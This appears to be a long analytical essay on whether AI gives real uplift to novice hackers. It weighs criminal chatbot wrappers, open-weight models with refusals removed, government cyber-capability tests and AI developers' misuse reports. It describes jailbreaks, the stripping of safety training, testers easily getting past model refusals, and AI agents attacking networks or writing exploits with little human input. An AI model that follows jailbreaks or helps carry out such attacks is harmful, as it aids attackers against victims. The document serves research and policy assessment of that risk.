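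In CyberScoop's *Underground AI models promise to be hackers ‘cyber pentesting waifu’*, Andy Piazza of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 said that most of the malware language models wrote in the company's internal tests was easy to detect. But he worried that users no longer need to know the vocabulary. Someone who has never heard of "lateral movement" can ask how to find other systems on the network and get a script. This is probably the best argument that criminal chatbots help novices in particular. Tests by specialists can't measure this benefit, because specialists already know the terms.

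### From "on sale" to "novices are helped"

Even a chatbot that works helps novices only if they use it, and the evidence on customers is thin.

| Service | Customers or users | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, 2023 | 84 payments in about eight weeks, worth $28,325 | Two cryptocurrency addresses that Lin and colleagues traced |
| WormGPT 4 | 571 Telegram subscribers | Channel page seen by Unit 42 |
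| KawaiiGPT | Over 500 registered, several hundred active each week | Its creator |
| Kriminal | Over 2,300 active users, over 18,400 messages | Its own website |
| Service with the leaked code | Over 4,000 registered, about 200 paying | Positive Technologies and ITMO University |

These are small numbers for services with worldwide publicity. Some of the WormGPT payments must have come from people who, like Lin and colleagues, received nothing. A Telegram subscriber may be a customer, a journalist or a security researcher. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* warns that nobody has verified Kriminal's figures. If they are right, the average user has sent about eight messages, which suggests curiosity more than sustained criminal use.

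By contrast, many people evidently wanted to try the free chatbots in Lin and colleagues' study. Those on FlowGPT had an average of 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of 100 popular chatbots with no malicious purpose. However, the counts don't separate attackers from people who were curious about what an unrestricted chatbot would say.

Many paying customers are probably beginners. A skilled hacker has little reason to pay for a wrapper, because Lin and colleagues found that free, published jailbreaks could produce very similar malicious output. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* cites Chester Wisniewski of Sophos, who says that scammers often target would-be scammers, the "script kiddies". This supports the objector's second premise, that novices use the tools. It also makes the third premise harder to establish, because a buyer who can't write a jailbreak is easier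 to cheat and less likely to notice when the code is wrong.

Sellers and security companies both have a motive to exaggerate. One website using the WormGPT name claims to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors, a figure that Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt. The Xanthorox analysis recommends Trend Micro's filtering product, and Unit 42's report advertises its AI security assessment. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a surge in AI crime tools, citing Cynthia Kaiser of Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection.

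Security companies sell protection against criminal AI, which is a reason to discount their general statements about collapsing barriers more than their test results. Much of the strongest evidence that criminal chatbots are overhyped also comes from these companies. Talos reported that FraudGPT was a scam, and Trend Micro called Xanthorox "somewhat underwhelming". Security companies gain little by publishing such findings, so they deserve more weight than the companies' warnings.

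### Dependence on mainstream models

The small customer numbers and poor test results could soon be out of date, because a wrapper improves whenever the model behind it does. Sancho and colleagues concluded that Xanthorox was exactly as strong as the model it used. Its seller could connect it to a better model without training anything, and customers would get the improvement the same day.

The dependence also limits what a wrapper can add. It has no hacking ability of its own, so its advantage over an ordinary commercial chatbot is that it answers requests the chatbot would refuse. A novice who can find a free jailbreak gets much the same thing, so the wrapper's uplift over a jailbroken chatbot may be close to zero. A wrapper can even be worse than the original model. Xanthorox, for example, had no internet access, and Sancho and colleagues suspect this was because its operator feared Google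 would notice what customers were doing with it.

The model's developer can also cut off the service, even unintentionally. When OpenAI retired two old models in January 2024, three of the services that Lin and colleagues had tested stopped working, though OpenAI wasn't trying to stop them. By March, only four of the nine were still available. Deliberate action may have a less lasting effect, since sellers can open new accounts or buy stolen keys. Google had disabled the Xanthorox accounts it found by February 2026, but Rapid7 still described the service and its prices in June.

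This means that criminal chatbots are mostly not a separate source of help. Someone who lists criminal chatbots, misused commercial models and uncensored open-weight models as three reasons to think the trigger has been met is largely counting the same models twice. The objector's first premise is true to the extent that the wrappers make jailbroken models easier to buy. But how much help the wrappers can offer depends on how capable the commercial models are and how well their safeguards work, and both are still changing. Training a more capable commercial model could therefore improve what criminals can buy, even though criminal chatbots have been on sale since 2023.

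Sellers may be becoming less dependent on closed models. At the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho thought that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the Gemini model behind Xanthorox. A year later, Positive Technologies and ITMO University estimated that open-weight models achieve results comparable to closed ones on cyber tasks. A seller who runs an open-weight model doesn't need an account that the model's developer could close.

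## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

Developers adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make it refuse some requests. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can adjust them again to make an "uncensored" model, which seldom refuses. The developer can't prevent this or recall the copies.

Safety training offers little protection against the removal of refusals. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers successfully tampered with all 21 open-weight models they tested. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test in which Alice, an AI security company, removed the refusals from six families of models and then gave them 110 harmful requests, including some for malware and phishing. The altered models answered between 96% and 100% of the requests, including one model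 that had refused them all before it was altered.

Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to help with an attack, but no better at hacking. Most studies of uncensored models measure how often they comply with requests. Evidence about their ability comes mainly from tests of the unaltered originals, which are often much larger than the models people download.

### How many there are

In the preprint *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, for names, tags and descriptions containing words such as "uncensored". The search ended in September 2025 and found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts. The preprint puts their total downloads at 43.1 million, although Hugging Face gave no figure for about a tenth of the repositories. For comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a popular ordinary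 model, had 38.4 million.

Download counts don't measure how many people use these models, because Hugging Face doesn't publish figures per person and someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time. The keyword search also missed altered models with innocent descriptions, and it probably picked up some models made for interactive fiction that nobody had altered to remove refusals, since "roleplay" was one of the search terms.

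Sokhansanj then gave unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and a few originals, and had another AI model grade the answers. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the originals with 19.2%. The grader counted even vague answers as compliance, and graded how fully a model answered rather than whether the answer would work. Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models five times their size, which isn't surprising because complying takes no skill.

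*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to the *Malla* study of criminal chatbots, looked for uncensored models that a keyword search would miss. It traced how models descend from one another and what data they were trained on, because a model derived from an uncensored one, or trained on a collection of harmful material, is probably uncensored too. A classifier trained on examples that included 1,218 known uncensored models identified 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104 candidates on Hugging Face. When tested, a sample of 84 answered 69% of harmful requests on average and 89% of those about malware, compared with 23% and 30% for models with safeguards.

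The total of 11,598 overstates the variety, because about three quarters are compressed copies of other models. It also includes models that nobody had trained to refuse. One of these, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is the most downloaded on the list, with nearly 20 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads, and several others among the ten are also early general-purpose models. Many people who downloaded them presumably wanted a free language model rather than an uncensored one.

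Hacking is also a minority interest among people who publish uncensored models. Lin and colleagues sorted the models by their descriptions and found 3,446 for sexual role-play, 807 for unrestricted coding and 413 for offensive security. WhiteRabbitNeo, one of the companies behind the offensive-security models, has published several series of them and runs a commercial website based on them. It presents the service as a "cybersecurity co-pilot", but a model that helps a professional test a company's defences can help an intruder with the same tasks, and users of underground forums have discussed WhiteRabbitNeo's models.

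More recent counts cover only some of the altered models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a free tool that automates the technique. He told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models. By his count, these had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

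| Count | Date | Models | Downloads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million | Depends on what publishers write about their models |
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | About 179 million (15,461 per model) | Includes models never trained to refuse |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Not given | Covers one technique |
| Weidmann | May 2026 | Over 3,500 | 13 million | Covers one tool, by its author's count |

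These figures overlap and can't be added up or read as a trend, although the tenfold rise in Michigan Public's report probably reflects real growth. The figures strongly support the objector's first premise, that the tools are within reach. Noam Schwartz, the head of Alice, told Michigan Public that removing refusals used to take a senior specialist at a leading laboratory and now takes a laptop costing about $400.

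The supply would also be hard to reduce, even though 20 Hugging Face accounts were responsible for 86% of the downloads in Sokhansanj's data. Lin and colleagues found a third of their uncensored models on at least one of five other sites, and Weidmann is working to keep his tool available if Hugging Face removes the altered models.

### How well open-weight models can hack

The most capable open-weight models improved quickly in 2026. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August among the year's main releases. The GLM models come from Z.ai and Kimi from Moonshot AI, both Chinese companies.

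UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test used 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, with partial credit for progress towards a working exploit. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

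The other test was the simulated company network with a 32-step attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Novices would still need to get that access, and a real network might have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacked.

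Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the model's offensive abilities amid growing fears about AI and hacking. It did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, which was still more than twice the 33% scored by K3, released three months earlier.

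This precaution should last longer than training a model to refuse, because people who remove a model's refusals can't recover material that it never learned. They could try to train the model on that material, but that is more work. But K3.1 Pro shows that a developer may gain little by removing such material. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot built the model on the same base as K3 and gave it much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Much of its hacking ability therefore probably comes from general skill at writing code and carrying out long tasks, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill without spoiling the product.

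### How far they trail closed models

Researchers measure the gap between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by finding the earlier closed model that an open-weight one matches. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared them on 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from technical non-expert to expert level. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated networks, which require a long series of actions, it matched a model almost seven months older. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

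CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old at the time. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry, of Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer gap, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag in hacking ability.

The gap in general ability is shorter. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months.

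An average gap can mislead when closed models advance in jumps, as they did with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A constant lag of six or seven months would mean an open-weight model matching it by October or November, but UK AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. K3 completed none of the 41 exploits, which shows that they had not done so by July. Uren's view that free models have nearly caught up was too strong for exploit-writing at that point, though K3.1 Pro may have closed much of the gap since then.

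Open-weight models' progress may also depend partly on closed models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, The Decoder reports. If he is right, the gap partly reflects how quickly one company can copy another, and open-weight models might improve more slowly if closed ones stopped improving.

### What a novice can run

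The models in these tests are larger than the ones most people have at home. The most common size in Sokhansanj's collection was about 8 billion parameters, in files of about 16 gigabytes. A mid-range gaming graphics card can run a model of that size, and some phones can run compressed versions. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Forkast gives its size as 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the size of those files.

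Combining the download counts with the test results is therefore a mistake. Millions of downloads are evidence that small uncensored models are popular, and the network test is evidence that a very large model can sometimes carry out an attack by itself. Neither is evidence that a teenager with a gaming computer has a model that can do this. A small model may still write a phishing email or explain a published flaw, which would meet the assistance version of the trigger but not, by itself, the success version.

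However, novices who lack the hardware for large models can pay a company to run them. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at the simulated network would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, at the developers' advertised prices. The same attempt cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison. Few attackers would find any of these prices a serious obstacle.

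They may not need an altered version either, because these large models' safeguards did little to prevent hacking in tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed help with writing exploits.

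Still, companies have begun to offer large models without even these safeguards. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that offers models run by many companies. In September 2026, Abliteration.ai began selling access to an altered GLM-5.3, the top model in Barry's ranking. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that customers can use it in a web browser or connect it to their own software. The company advertised it for offensive security work that other models refuse, and had not yet introduced robust identity checks.

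This service is close to what the objector has in mind, because it combines a capable model, few refusals and no need for special hardware. Z.ai can't cut it off, but Abliteration.ai can log customers' requests, ban customers or shut down, and police can ask it for records. A novice who uses a hosted model gives up much of the secrecy of running one locally.

### Why nobody knows how much novices use them

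A company that runs its own model can record what people ask it and search the records for misuse. When someone runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer receives no such record, and the computer doesn't even need an internet connection. De Gregorio (2025) writes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that attacks are hard to trace to a particular open-weight model because the user can disable any watermark, a hidden pattern meant to identify a model's output.

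Researchers therefore have to infer how people use these models from other sources, such as forums. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Most promoted services built on the models. In the rest, experienced users explained how to set up a free substitute for services such as WormGPT. These lessons are some of the better evidence that novices want uncensored models, since skilled users would hardly need the instructions. But they don't show that anyone followed the instructions or went on to attack anyone.

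Alice found a similar exchange on a cybercrime forum, according to Michigan Public. One user wanted to get around an AI model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. This makes it plausible that criminals use such tools, but it is a single conversation about fraud and doesn't show how often they use them in intrusions.

Lin and colleagues examined the settings, network traffic and user comments of web services and identified 52 that run on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They also found 229 free programs built on uncensored models, most of them for harmless purposes. They classed 14 as malicious, all of which were for sexual role-play or stories. These counts cover services, not customers, so they don't show how many people ask for help with hacking. The researchers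 started their search from directories of AI applications, including two for sexual chatbots, which presumably raised the share of role-play.

The most direct evidence would come from an attacker's own computer or server, if police seized it or the attacker left it open to the internet. Such a machine might contain the model, the requests and the results. But investigators see few of these machines, and the attackers they catch may well be more careless than the rest.

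So the number of novices who attack with uncensored models is unknown. The lack of records isn't evidence that there are few, since the attackers who most want to avoid notice have the best reason to run a model locally, and counts of misuse based on AI companies' own records will miss them. The objector can't use the missing records as evidence either, because most of the visible demand is for uses other than hacking.

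### The dispute over uncensored models

Supporters of uncensored models point out that refusals obstruct legitimate work. People who test a company's security need to imitate attackers, and a model that refuses to write an exploit can't help them do this. The co-founder of Abliteration.ai, whom SC Media calls Devon, wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible". Schwartz accepts that uncensored models are useful for security research and for catching criminals, although his company warns about the dangers. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off an attack.

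UK AISI lists privacy, low cost and the ability to adapt a model to a particular task as benefits of open weights in general, and its own safety researchers use open-weight models for some of their work. A company dealing with a break-in may not want to send details of its network to an AI developer.

Weidmann defends uncensored models on broader grounds. He compares AI to a search engine and regards criminal use as an unavoidable consequence of making a useful tool. He also objects to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask, and fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

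The critics worry more about the same models reaching people who mean harm. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert quoted by SC Media, compares uncensored models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Sirisha Rambhatla of the University of Waterloo argues that a capable model without safeguards can cause harm on a scale no one person could manage by hand. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told Michigan Public that he was more worried about encouragement than information, because some altered models respond to a violent plan with enthusiasm. Encouragement could matter for hacking too, if it led more beginners to attempt an attack.

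Checking customers' identities could settle some of this disagreement. A security firm can prove its identity, so a host could offer it an uncensored model and turn away anonymous users. OpenAI already does something similar with Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. Identity checks would not satisfy Weidmann, who wants the models to be available to everyone, and they would not affect copies that people run at home. SC Media reports that security firms differ over how much they need such services, and that some prefer to adapt existing models themselves.

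For a novice trigger, the most important part of Weidmann's case is his comparison with a search engine. If he is right, uncensored models give beginners almost no extra help. If they help much more than a search engine does, the objector's case is stronger, but so is the critics' case against publishing such models. Orr's test can't settle this, because it measured only how often the altered models answered.

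## What AI developers report about misuse of their own models

Developers can see what people ask of models hosted on the developers' own servers, but not what people do with downloaded models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google search their records of these requests for misuse and publish some of what they find. Their reports are evidence for the objector's second and third premises, that novices use AI tools for hacking and that the tools help them achieve more.

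### How a misuse report comes about

AI developers usually start looking for misuse with classifiers, automatic filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. Investigators then look for what the filters missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes investigators' use of Clio, a tool that finds patterns across large numbers of conversations. Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes how investigators found one set of North Korean accounts through public reporting and expanded it with information from partner organisations.

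Investigators also try to find out who is behind an account. OpenAI (2025) linked one ChatGPT account to a hacking group partly because its owner registered it with an email address that had reportedly been used to send phishing messages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes other accounts that seemed to belong to Russian-speaking criminals, who had posted evidence of their work on Telegram. The company then bans the accounts and uses what it has learned to improve its filters. SecurityBrief reports that Google does much the same.

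Last, the company picks some cases to publish. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic described its cases as representative of broader patterns, though it had chosen them because they clearly illustrated new trends. By September 2026 it was more cautious, warning in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and calling them the most notable and novel it had found. Cases chosen this way are poor evidence of what most attackers do.

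### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's largest published study, covers many more people than the company's case reports. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These are only some of the accounts the company banned, because the study chose those with enough detail to identify the methods involved.

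The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched it against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the research organisation MITRE. They made 13,873 observations of 482 methods. Anthropic gave some of the results to Verizon for its yearly report on data breaches.

| What the accounts used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, by any method | 84.4% |
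| Developing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Most of this misuse is preparation. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers mainly want help to build malicious software and hide it, and seldom ask for decisions in the middle of a break-in. The figure in the last row may instead be low because many of these people never got into a network and so had nothing to move through. The figure for collecting data doesn't show whether they got in, because a request for malware that steals files would presumably count even if the malware never reached a victim.

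How far this help supports the third premise depends on how often the malware was what held the attacker back.

### The risk score

Guru and colleagues gave every account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score. It combines three components:

score = threat posed by the user + the model's contribution to the requested harm + observed or potential impact

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their components, so the score is zero if any component is zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks a component will fail. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, so they added the components instead. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Multiplying would give a score of zero because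 the user has no harmful intent, even though the model has given real help towards a possible attack.

Some invented figures show how much the score depends on whether its components are multiplied or added. Suppose each component runs from 0 to 1 and all three count equally. A beginner with clear criminal intent gets working malware from the model, and nobody finds a victim. Anthropic might rate the threat at 0.5, the model's contribution at 0.9 and the impact at 0. Multiplying these ratings gives a score of 0, while adding them and scaling the total to 100 gives 47, almost exactly the average of 46.8 in the real study.

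Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict success, so a high score isn't evidence of a successful attack. The score fits a trigger based on assistance to novices much better than one based on novices' success.

### Skill and risk

The finding that most helps the objector is that Guru and colleagues' rating of each user's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). They took the skill rating out of the score first so that they weren't comparing it with itself. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

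The number of methods users got AI help with was also a poor guide to their skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users got help with about 16 methods on average and the most skilled with about 20. Anthropic concludes that AI can now do technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves.

That may well be right, but the weak correlation could arise in other ways:

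- **The score partly measures need.** One component is how much the model contributed. A skilled hacker may need little help and a beginner a great deal, which would weaken the link between skill and score even if the beginner's attack went nowhere.
- **Some people are missing.** Suppose investigators notice a user who is either obviously skilled or asking for something obviously dangerous. Unskilled people with feeble requests then never enter the data, and without them skill and danger look less connected than they are.
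- **Skill is hard to judge.** Anthropic presumably has to infer much of it from what people type, and an imprecise rating weakens any correlation.

There is also no comparable figure from before people had AI models, so the study can't show that skill used to matter more. The written report doesn't give the number of novices among the 832, which is the figure most needed to support the second premise.

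### The rise in higher-risk accounts

The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half-year to 56.1% in the second. Requests for help finding valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and requests for help with automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests for help developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and requests for help with phishing by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues also saw more people of low and medium skill using Claude in live operations, but give no figures.

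They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. As a hypothetical example, suppose 300 low-risk and 300 higher-risk users misuse Claude in each half-year, so nothing changes among the attackers.

| | Low-risk users caught | Higher-risk users caught | Higher-risk share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 200 of 300 | 100 of 300 | 33% |
| Second half-year | 200 of 300 | 255 of 300 | 56% |

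For better detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching higher-risk users and no better at catching the rest. That would be a large improvement, but the company was working on detecting serious misuse. In August 2025, about when the second half-year began, it announced that it was developing a classifier for a new kind of data extortion and had introduced new ways to detect malware. The way accounts were selected could also have added to the rise, since a long session with an agent probably leaves more detail to classify than a few questions to a chatbot.

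Some of the rise is probably real, because models got much better at long technical tasks during that year and 80% of the users in the study had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. But the rise is in the *share* of selected accounts with worrying scores. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which doesn't follow from a rise in that share.

### Who was a novice, and who broke in

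The clearest case of a novice is in Anthropic's report from the spring of 2025. This person had limited coding skills and started with a basic toolkit that someone else had probably written. With Claude's help, they added facial recognition and dark web searches, and turned a simple malware generator into one with a full graphical interface, designed to get past security software. Anthropic had not confirmed that anyone used the malware against a victim.

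In August 2025 Anthropic described someone in Britain who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January. The basic program cost $400, a full kit $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. The seller appeared unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet Anthropic judged the product capable. Anthropic reported advertisements and prices but no sales figures or victims.

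The seller's customers might also be novices, but for them the kit would be much like MPack in 2006. AI would have given them something new only if the kit was better or cheaper than the ransomware already on sale.

Despite its heading, "No-code malware", a third case in the same report involved a Russian-speaking developer with strong knowledge of the inner workings of Windows, who still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. The people in the other two cases may therefore also be more skilled than they appear, because the conversations can look similar whether someone is unable to do the work or just prefers to have Claude do it.

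Anthropic's report on North Korean IT workers has better evidence that users depended on the model. The workers took remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Some asked Claude how to use Outlook or what a smiley meant, and apparently couldn't write basic code alone, but they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. Earlier workers had trained for years. This was employment fraud rather than hacking, but the case makes it more believable that AI can replace technical training over months of real work.

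The break-ins that Anthropic has confirmed mostly involve people with more skill, or people whose skill is hard to judge. A state-linked espionage campaign run by a skilled group got the highest score in the 832-account study. In September 2026 Anthropic described hackers in Changsha, China, who broke into an education company and a retailer. Two were undergraduates, but they were studying computing and one had interned at a security firm.

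The lone hacktivist who used stolen keys is the best candidate for a novice with real victims. This French speaker targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into advanced attackers. But the hacktivist also built a scanner for finding exposed keys and exploited a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Claude helped develop the exploit, and the published account doesn't show what the hacktivist could have done alone.

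| Case | Skill | Results outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Malware builder, 2025 | Limited | None confirmed |
| British ransomware seller, 2025 | Limited | Ransomware on sale, no victims reported |
| Russian-speaking developer, 2025 | Strong | Samples on VirusTotal within two hours, possibly from victims |
| Data extortionist, 2025 | Unclear, but supplied Claude with preferred methods | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
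| Changsha group, 2026 | Computing students among them | Several break-ins |
| Hacktivist, 2026 | Unclear | Access to at least 14 organisations |

Anthropic has good evidence that the person was a novice in some cases and a confirmed attack in others, but it has no case with both, which is what the objector needs.

### "Nothing new" from OpenAI

OpenAI's reports are less alarming. Between February 2024 and October 2025, the company disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks that misused its models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) concludes that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster, not gain novel offensive capability".

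This doesn't contradict the third premise, because a technique that is old to security specialists can be new to the person using it. A teenager who gets working malware of a familiar kind from a chatbot has gained a great deal, even though the world's stock of hacking methods hasn't changed. Anthropic describes barriers as collapsing, but it also found that none of the attacks in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique, so the two companies disagree less about the facts than their language suggests.

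OpenAI's published malware cases also give the objector little support, because the people in them seem to have been skilled already. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian speaker who already understood how Windows works and used ChatGPT to refine and debug Windows malware. The criminals on Telegram were likewise trying to improve remote-access and password-stealing programs.

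The October finding is also more than a year old. OpenAI has since released models that it rates as High and then Critical for hacking, and a judgement about what attackers got from the models of 2025 doesn't apply to those. OpenAI's later public reports give little newer evidence. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, from February 2026, has case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations but none of malware. In August 2026 the company banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda campaign whose accounts it banned the same month.

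OpenAI sounds more worried when it writes about policy. It argues in a cybersecurity plan that malicious groups don't need the most advanced models to cause real harm. The objector would agree, but the statement is about attackers in general and isn't a finding about novices.

### Google and Microsoft

Google's assessment of misuse has changed more than OpenAI's. Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, recalls that in January 2025 the company found attackers using its Gemini models mostly to work more productively. By November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had found that malware in active operations was using AI to change its behaviour as it ran. In May 2026 the group described attackers using AI on an "industrial scale". Larsen adds in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that the group had found the first criminal use of a zero-day exploit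 that it believed AI had helped to develop.

In September, Google described a criminal who used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in under six hours, according to CyberInsider. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) reports that the operation collected thousands of logins. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (quoted in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*).

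If Hultquist is right, the second premise follows almost automatically, since "all threat actors" includes novices. But his claim is an assumption rather than a count, and "some capacity" could mean translating a single email. The six-hour operation is also weak evidence about the attacker's skill, because the attacker gave the agents prepared instructions, and writing good ones for such a task may take considerable knowledge.

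The finding from November 2026 could matter more for novices. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that one AI framework exploited flaws without any human input. The flaws already had fixes, so the targets were of a kind that novices can reach. A beginner with such a framework wouldn't need to find or understand an exploit. However, the lack of human input doesn't show whether a beginner set up or ran this one.

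Google owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, and its reports draw on those investigations as well as on Gemini's records. This gives Google a clear advantage over Anthropic and OpenAI as a source, because it can start from a victim and work back to the attacker's tools, including other companies' models. Small businesses presumably seldom hire Mandiant, so its data may include few attacks on the easiest targets.

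Microsoft also investigates attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 it described CaptiveCrunch, a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic later recognised the method in the work of a suspected Russian espionage group that attacked hotel guests through the wifi and used Claude to run much of its operation. Because Microsoft saw the attack and Anthropic saw the conversations with Claude, their combined account is much stronger than either could give alone, but it concerns experienced spies rather than novices.

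### Attackers missing from the records

Banned accounts are the ones a company noticed, and some attackers are easier to notice than others, so the bans aren't a representative sample. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Careless beginners would then be over-represented among the bans. But beginners who can't get past a commercial model's refusals may buy a criminal chatbot instead, which would make them under-represented. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

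An account also doesn't always represent one person. The seller of a wrapper may send hundreds of customers' requests through a single account, and one attacker can open several accounts. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from its owner.

Many attackers also spread their work over several models. An OpenAI investigator told reporters that this leaves the company with "just a glimpse" of how attackers use any one model (Axios, *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025). A novice could get a phishing email from ChatGPT and malware from Claude, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would see how the two were used together.

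Of the 832 selected accounts, 67.3% developed malware. This percentage can't be converted into a share of Claude's users, of all attackers or of all novices who try to hack something. That would require knowing the size of each group, and the company can observe only the number of Claude's users.

### The developers' interests

Outsiders can't check most of these findings because the conversations are private, and the companies have a stake in how readers interpret the findings. Google promoted its own defence product in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) on the day it published its November findings.

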